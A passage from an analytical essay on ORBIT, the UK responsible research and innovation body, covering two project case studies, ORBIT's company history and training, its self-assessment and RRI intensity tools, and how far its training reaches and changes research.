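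ORBIT recognises the gap. The handbook says that it is difficult to set criteria for whether research matches public preferences, and suggests that this is probably why people use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a substitute. The seventeen goals cover matters such as poverty, inequality and climate change, and ORBIT regards them as an imperfect but useful starting point. It is easier to use them to justify a project than to stop one, because almost any project serves at least one of the goals. The robot team could cite the goal on health, and a care workers' union could cite the one on decent work.

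If a team is willing to stop, the framework can help it see why it should, but it cannot make an unwilling team stop. That would require a criterion fixed in advance and someone outside the team with the authority to apply it, which SPICE had in its panel and its funder. A team could add such a check to the process column as a stage gate, but it would have to choose both to add the check and which criterion to use.

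### Crowdsourcing in Norway

Two research projects have reported in detail on using parts of the framework. *Practicing responsible research and innovation in a crowdsourcing project in Norway* (Fossum, Barkved and Throne-Holst, 2019) combines the four Ps with the original dimensions of Stilgoe and colleagues rather than EPSRC's verbs. It reports on iResponse, a project that ran from 2015 to 2018 and studied how to collect environmental data from the public online. An early survey of 1,933 people in Norway's five largest cities found that they were fairly relaxed about such data collection but less willing to share information about what happened inside their homes.

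The first of three case studies tried to estimate how much household wood burning adds to air pollution. The researchers planned a mobile app in which people would report each week how much wood they had burned, in what kind of stove and where. At a workshop, stakeholders objected that this could let others trace users. The team switched to a web app that asked only for a postcode, and accepted less precise maps. Stakeholders also warned that reporting firewood use is dull, so the researchers added other methods, including a program that collected stove types from property advertisements.

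Residents in the second case study, on flooding from heavy rain, knew little about the problem, so the researchers had to explain it before they could ask for help. Planting more greenery was a favoured remedy, but discussion revealed that leaves from street trees can block the drains.

The team discontinued the third, an online map on which residents would comment on city planning. The city had no single unit in charge and no staff to handle the replies, and residents whose requests went unanswered would probably have lost trust in the city. Fossum and colleagues count this decision as responsiveness, because the team had learned that the activity was undesirable at the time. It is the closest either project came to stopping something because of the framework. However, the survey was supposed to go out in the city's name, so the officials' reluctance might have ended it even without the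 framework.

Fossum and colleagues draw four lessons. Projects need enough time to recruit and involve representative participants, which is hard on a three-year grant. Researchers need skills from outside their own discipline, including information security and the ability to explain their work to the public. Digital tools should be flexible enough to adapt as needs change. Researchers also need good alliances with public officials, as the third case showed. The time and the outside skills would cost money, which a team must request before the project starts, when it knows least about what it will need.

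### Monthly workshops in ReEnTrust

*Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (2023), by Zhao, Patel and colleagues, including Jirotka, describes a more regular routine. Their project, ReEnTrust, was a two-year UK study of why people trust or distrust online platforms. Specialists in AI, psychology, mental health and human-computer interaction set out to build a "mediation tool" through which users could discuss an algorithm's decisions with the platform.

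After three attempts at a format, the project settled on a one-hour workshop each month. A representative of each partner team kept a log of what the team had done to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, and the others asked questions about it. A colleague with more than five years' experience of responsible innovation ran the meetings. Zhao and colleagues used the four verbs as their headings, without the four Ps, and analysed recordings of seven workshops held between September 2019 and January 2021.

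They report two changes to the design. The technical team had planned the mediation tool as a chatbot. At the December 2019 workshop, a researcher reported that a volunteer advisory group saw no real mediation in the scenarios, because the platform explained its requirements but gave users no options. The team dropped the chatbot style, which most stakeholders distrusted, for a design that gave users more say. The other change concerned a scenario about online recruitment. The technical researcher was stuck because the scenario displayed personal characteristics that the law forbids recruitment sites to ask about. After discussing the problem together, the teams revised the scenario and avoided fictional candidates who would raise more legal disputes.

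These changes were substantial and came while they were still easy to make, though ordinary user testing might have exposed the first problem and a lawyer might have spotted the second. The workshops clearly helped specialists share information that they might otherwise not have shared in time. They also had unusually good conditions, with an experienced leader and committed senior staff, both of which Zhao and colleagues consider essential.

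In both projects, the researchers assessed their own work and had no comparable team working without the framework. Both studies also appeared in journals connected with ORBIT. The researchers were open about problems, which makes the studies more convincing than these limitations might suggest, but neither study tested all sixteen cells of the grid.

ReEnTrust's main problem was that only a few members attended the workshops. One of them said at the last meeting that it was "quite difficult for us to measure" how far the discussions reached everyone else. Zhao and colleagues recommend commitment from the leaders and most of the team, someone in each part of the project who knows enough about responsible innovation, a systematic record of what the discussions change, and a willingness to learn by trial and error. The same member suggested a simpler practice from agile software development,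 which is to begin each meeting by asking whether people had done what they promised at the previous one.

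## The ORBIT observatory, its tools and its training, 2013–2026

ReEnTrust's workshops depended on a colleague with years of experience in responsible innovation. Most computing projects have no such colleague. *The observatory for responsible research and innovation in ICT* (Eden, Stahl and colleagues, 2015) describes RRI as a network of responsibilities shared by many people, who are unlikely to know what they could do or what has worked elsewhere. As a first remedy, the FRRIICT team built and tested an online observatory where researchers, funders and others could exchange examples of problems and good practice.

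### From a website to a company

The FRRIICT team had wanted the observatory to sustain itself, but the next version, ORBIT, needed a new grant. It began in January 2017 as a five-year EPSRC project, worth about £450,000 according to De Montfort. Besides web pages, it offered help from people, for example with research proposals.

ORBIT launched publicly a year later, on 30 January 2018, at the Palace of Westminster. De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project* lists among the speakers EPSRC's deputy chief executive, a deputy director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online. Stahl argued that if research receives a lot of money, "society has a legitimate right to be informed and involved". ORBIT also started a journal that charged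 neither authors nor readers. ORBIT is now an academic partner of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, which Elsevier publishes.

To continue its work after the grant, the team set up ORBIT-RRI Ltd on 3 December 2020. The University of Oxford gives 31 December 2021 as the end of the EPSRC project, and ORBIT gives January 2022. The company is limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. ORBIT lists five members: De Montfort University, the University of Oxford and three directors. De Montfort University's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* calls the company a spin-off that the two universities own jointly, and doesn't mention the directors.

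ORBIT earns its income from training and consultancy, and puts any surplus into free tools and courses. It says that its prices reflect the cost of delivery and that most bookings by doctoral centres fit within standard EPSRC training budgets. Much of its income therefore probably still comes indirectly from EPSRC. Endole's *Orbit Rri Limited*, a summary of the company's public filings, lists five employees and net assets of about £19,600 at the end of July 2024, but no figure for turnover.

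Most of the work is for Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), each of which trains yearly groups of PhD students in one research area. A centre can commission a single day or a programme that runs through a four-year doctorate, and ORBIT adapts the case studies to the students' field. It does not sell places to individuals. Other courses cover stakeholder engagement and the design of ethical AI systems. Individual researchers can use the AREA 4P guide, three half-hour introductory courses and three online tools for free.

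### A day's training

The main course lasts from nine to five and assumes no knowledge of RRI. ORBIT's *RRI Training, built around the AREA framework* explains that participants spend the morning learning where RRI came from and going through the four verbs with examples from real projects. In the afternoon they apply the verbs and the four Ps to their own work and draft an action plan. They receive a certificate listing what the course covered, and the director of a CDT can cite it in reports to UKRI.

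In the 2020 handbook's exercises, participants write down how far they feel responsible, as researchers, for what other people do with their work, and how far, as citizens, they hold companies responsible for how products affect people's lives. The two questions work well together because someone who thinks that a robot's uses are "not our part" may be much less forgiving of the company that sells the robot.

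In another exercise, small groups receive cards naming different parts of society and sort them into those with "agency" and those without. ORBIT defines a researcher's agency as the ability to influence how people use a technology. The groups then discuss who should have a platform to shape their research, and whose ideas might harm it. At the end of the day, participants write down three things they could do next.

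ORBIT calls the day a "taster", which seems right. The FRRIICT interviews had shown that an hour's conversation could bring out concerns people had never discussed, but it takes longer to learn to run a workshop with care workers or to change a project's design because of what they say.

### The self-assessment

The self-assessment is an online questionnaire. It combines parts of AREA with topics from the European Commission's version of RRI, such as open access to results and science education. Users read statements about their work, for example that "we have mechanisms in place" to consider a technology's effects on employment. ORBIT's *Self assessment tool* offers the same five answers each time:

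- **Unaware:** the user does not know how the organisation deals with the matter.
- **Reactive:** the organisation acts only when a requirement forces it to.
- **Defined:** the organisation has set out how to do it.
- **Proactive:** the organisation encourages it.
- **Strategic:** the organisation demands it of every project.

The user gets a radar graph, a many-sided chart on which a weak area shows up as a dent. The user can quickly see, for example, that a group has thought about publishing its data but never about who might lose a job.

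However, all five answers concern the organisation's policy. A researcher who has spent months on the possible misuse of a system may have to choose "unaware" if the department has no policy on it, while a colleague who has never thought about misuse can choose "strategic" if the university has a rule. Some statements do not fit the answers at all. For example, the top answer to the statement that the team can choose the most appropriate research method is that the organisation mandates this for all projects. The graph is more useful to a head of department than to someone checking whether a particular project is responsible.

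### Scoring how much RRI a project needs

EPSRC accepts that some research needs less attention to its consequences than other research, but leaves researchers to work out how much. Martin de Heaver, who was ORBIT's director, proposed a method in *RRI intensity* with Jirotka, Stahl and other colleagues. They wanted to avoid both wasting research money on unnecessary consultation and exposing society to innovations that nobody has thought through. A team would calculate its "RRI intensity level" while defining the project, most likely for a grant application, so that it could plan and cost the work.

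The team first enters the technology readiness level it hopes to reach by the end of the project. NASA developed this nine-point scale for space technology. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the technology works in a laboratory, and at level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in use.

Next the team rates the technology's "innovation potential", meaning its possible effect on society, from 1 to 5. The team counts how many of the UN's seventeen Sustainable Development Goals the technology might affect, for better or worse, and decides whether it can quantify the effect. De Heaver and colleagues considered other standards, such as human rights and philosophical ethics, but thought they were not specific enough to guide practical decisions.

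The team then looks up the two results in a grid to find the intensity level, also from 1 to 5. This version combines the lookups and merges rows with identical scores.

| Readiness at end of project | No clear effect (potential 1) | One goal, unquantified (2) | Two or more goals, unquantified (3) | One goal, quantified (4) | Two or more goals, quantified (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
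| **8** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **5–7** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **3–4** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **1–2** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

De Heaver and colleagues score an example tool that tells parents and teachers how many data trackers a children's tablet game contains. The tool needs little further development, so its readiness is 8. It could affect one goal, health and wellbeing, because companies' use of personal data affects people's lives, but the size of the effect is hard to quantify. Its innovation potential is therefore 2. On the grid, these scores give an intensity level of 4, which might mean focus groups or juries of parents and children during development, and perhaps some coordination with games manufacturers.

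A low score may require only adequate supervision and discussion within the wider team or department. A high score may require agreed stage gates and extensive work with people outside the project, possibly including policymakers. No project can score zero, because De Heaver and colleagues think every project needs some RRI.

They allow for exceptions. A technology that poses a significant risk scores 5 regardless of its grid score, though they expect few such technologies. A low-scoring project within a larger research programme should report its implications to the programme's manager, and its score rises if nobody has done any RRI for the programme as a whole.

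They also suggest that funders match projects to organisations by "RRI maturity", rated on a five-level scale, which would indicate the highest intensity an organisation could handle. ORBIT puts most UK research institutions between levels 2 and 3. If that is right and funders applied the rule strictly, most universities could not take on the children's games tool.

### Problems with the score

A project's score in the grid depends more on whether its effects are quantified than on how large they are. Suppose a team at readiness level 1 has an idea for a chip and can show that it would save a little electricity and carbon. This is a quantified effect on two goals, so the project scores 5. Another team at the same stage wants to recognise faces in crowds. Nobody has measured how that would affect justice or inequality, so the project scores 2 unless somebody declares it a significant risk.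 A team could therefore keep its score down by not looking for figures.

The handbook for ORBIT's course reverses the columns, so unquantified effects have the higher potential. The chip and the face recognition project would then swap scores. This order seems better because unquantified effects need more investigation, but the handbook gives no reason for the difference, which may be a mistake. The children's games tool scores 4 in both versions.

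A more basic problem with scoring by readiness is that a project can score low while it is still easy to change. De Heaver and colleagues argue that public engagement achieves little in basic research, because nobody can describe realistic consequences or say who will be affected, whereas people can understand a nearly finished product. But a nearly finished product is harder to change, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma. The project on children's games would score 2 instead of 4 if it aimed only for a proof of concept, yet the team might decide at that stage what counts as a tracker and whether the warning is for the parent or the child.

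The FRRIICT team had criticised researchers for calling their work fundamental when social responsibility came up. A low score could give researchers an official reason to do so. De Heaver and colleagues try to prevent this by insisting that even highly conceptual work is not exempt, but a team with a low score is still advised to do less.

The score also depends on what the team can imagine. The postdoctoral researcher with the ball-throwing robot might well have entered "no clear effect", which gives a 2 for a laboratory demonstration. Someone who expected such robots to change work and health care would get a 3. ORBIT partly deals with this by telling users of its online form to show their answers to colleagues from as many fields as possible, although the team chooses those colleagues. The form also includes a sensible question about risks or benefits beyond the UN goals, such as existential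 risk.

De Heaver and colleagues describe the method as "as yet untested in real-world scenarios" and say they are doing research to evaluate it. They also acknowledge that five levels may be too few. ORBIT nevertheless uses the method in its free action plan tool, which combines the intensity level with the self-assessment to produce questions for the team to work on.

### Structure, creativity and box-ticking

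Supporters of RRI disagree about how much structure researchers need. Some have written detailed methods, while others want researchers to decide creatively what responsibility means for a project. De Heaver and colleagues think the appeal to creativity was well meant, because nobody wanted RRI to seem to discourage curiosity. But they think it left people without experience unable to plan, cost or justify the work, and that this contributed to RRI's uneven adoption in computing.

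Their main comparison is with surgery. When hospitals tried checklists, surgeons were sceptical, but the lists reduced errors and improved results for patients. Pilots have used checklists for years. De Heaver and colleagues argue that a simple procedure for the routine parts of a complex job frees experts to be creative where it matters. They add that they do not want to turn RRI itself into a checklist.

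The comparison supports them only up to a point. A surgical team can tell whether an answer on its checklist is correct, and a hospital can count infections and deaths before and after it introduces the checklist. But a research team that ticks "public engagement" may have held only one perfunctory meeting, and there is no agreed measure of whether the research became more responsible.

ORBIT recognises this danger and warns in its handbook that RRI "is not an algorithm that can be employed with guaranteed results". EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* likewise rules out a single prescriptive checklist. The intensity level is probably safest for deciding how much time and money to request. A doctoral student budgeting for two focus groups, for example, will find a rough number more useful than encouragement to be creative.

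### The training requirement and ORBIT's reach

EPSRC created much of the demand for ORBIT's courses. According to the handbook, EPSRC's 2018 call for new CDTs made RRI training mandatory for all their PhD students. The centres did not have to hire ORBIT to provide it. In December 2019 the University of Cambridge held a compulsory introductory day for first-year students in six new centres, and its own research integrity and training staff led the morning.

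The most specific figure for ORBIT's reach comes from De Montfort's REF 2021 entry, *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, which credits ORBIT with training approximately 1,000 PhD students in 22 CDTs during the current round of centres. De Montfort had a strong incentive to report a high number, because it co-led the project, is a member of the company and was submitting the entry for assessment, but the figure is specific enough to check.

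ORBIT's latest figures are larger and vaguer. It reports working relationships with more than 25 UK universities. In *What is RRI?*, ORBIT says it has trained "thousands of PhD candidates" and collaborated with hundreds of academic institutions and other organisations. It doesn't date these totals or define a collaboration. Every figure for the number of people trained comes from ORBIT or one of its member universities.

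For a time the funder also referred researchers to ORBIT. *People at the Heart of ICT*, an undated UKRI guide for grant applicants, told them to consider everyone their technology might affect, from the planning stage onwards, and mentioned the "EPSRC-funded Orbit service" as a source of help. Neither EPSRC's current policy nor UKRI's page on responsible innovation, updated in July 2026, mentions ORBIT. That page directs researchers to AREA and companies to PAS 440, a guidance standard on responsible innovation.

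EPSRC's general policy does not make RRI training a condition of every grant, so ORBIT overstates the requirement when it tells universities that EPSRC "mandates" this training for funded research. On its course page, ORBIT says more cautiously that requirements vary between institutions and Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs).

The rule is firmer for doctoral centres. UKRI's *Award of contract for the supply of Training Provider* (2023) states that all students in EPSRC-funded CDTs receive RRI training. The contract was for training EPSRC's own staff, and it went to another body, the UK Research Integrity Office, for up to £49,530. The training was mainly for research portfolio managers, who hold about 180 posts and help decide what EPSRC funds. Ten years after EPSRC adopted AREA, UKRI expected most of those attending to have "a very low current level of RRI understanding and awareness",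 apparently lower than that of the students.

### Companies outside the requirement

None of these rules applies to a company that pays for its own research. De Heaver and colleagues note that private organisations carry out a large share of innovation, while much of the academic discussion of RRI concerns publicly funded work. They say it is not obvious that the arguments for RRI are relevant to companies or that its incentives suit them. Stahl's argument at the launch does not cover self-funded company research either, if the money he meant is public. He did say that companies have a duty to consider society's needs, but EPSRC cannot enforce that duty by withholding grants from companies that do not apply for them.

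ORBIT has begun to offer training to industry. Its *Responsible Research and Innovation training, built for you* cites the European Union's AI Act, which has legally required organisations since February 2025 to make sure their people are AI-literate. This gives companies a reason to buy a course, though staff can understand an AI system well without asking whether the company should build it. The doctoral training may reach industry more effectively, since some of the students will go on to work there.

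### Whether the training changes research

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether ORBIT's training changed participants' research. The closest study is a pilot project on EPSRC's framework as a whole. For *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* (2023), Rose, Shortland and colleagues interviewed and surveyed EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students about AREA's influence on their work. They note that there has been little empirical work on whether responsible innovation training "actually changes design practices".

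The survey, held between September and November 2022, drew 138 responses from 30 institutions, including 103 from PhD students. More than half of the responses came from five institutions. Rose and colleagues circulated the survey through social media, interviewees and the people who run doctoral programmes, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered EPSRC's framework in general, so it was not a test of ORBIT's course.

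Some material for such a test may already exist. According to ORBIT's *An external training partner for your Centre for Doctoral Training*, the centre receives a record after each course of who took part and the analyses participants made of their own projects. A researcher could compare those analyses with what the students went on to build.
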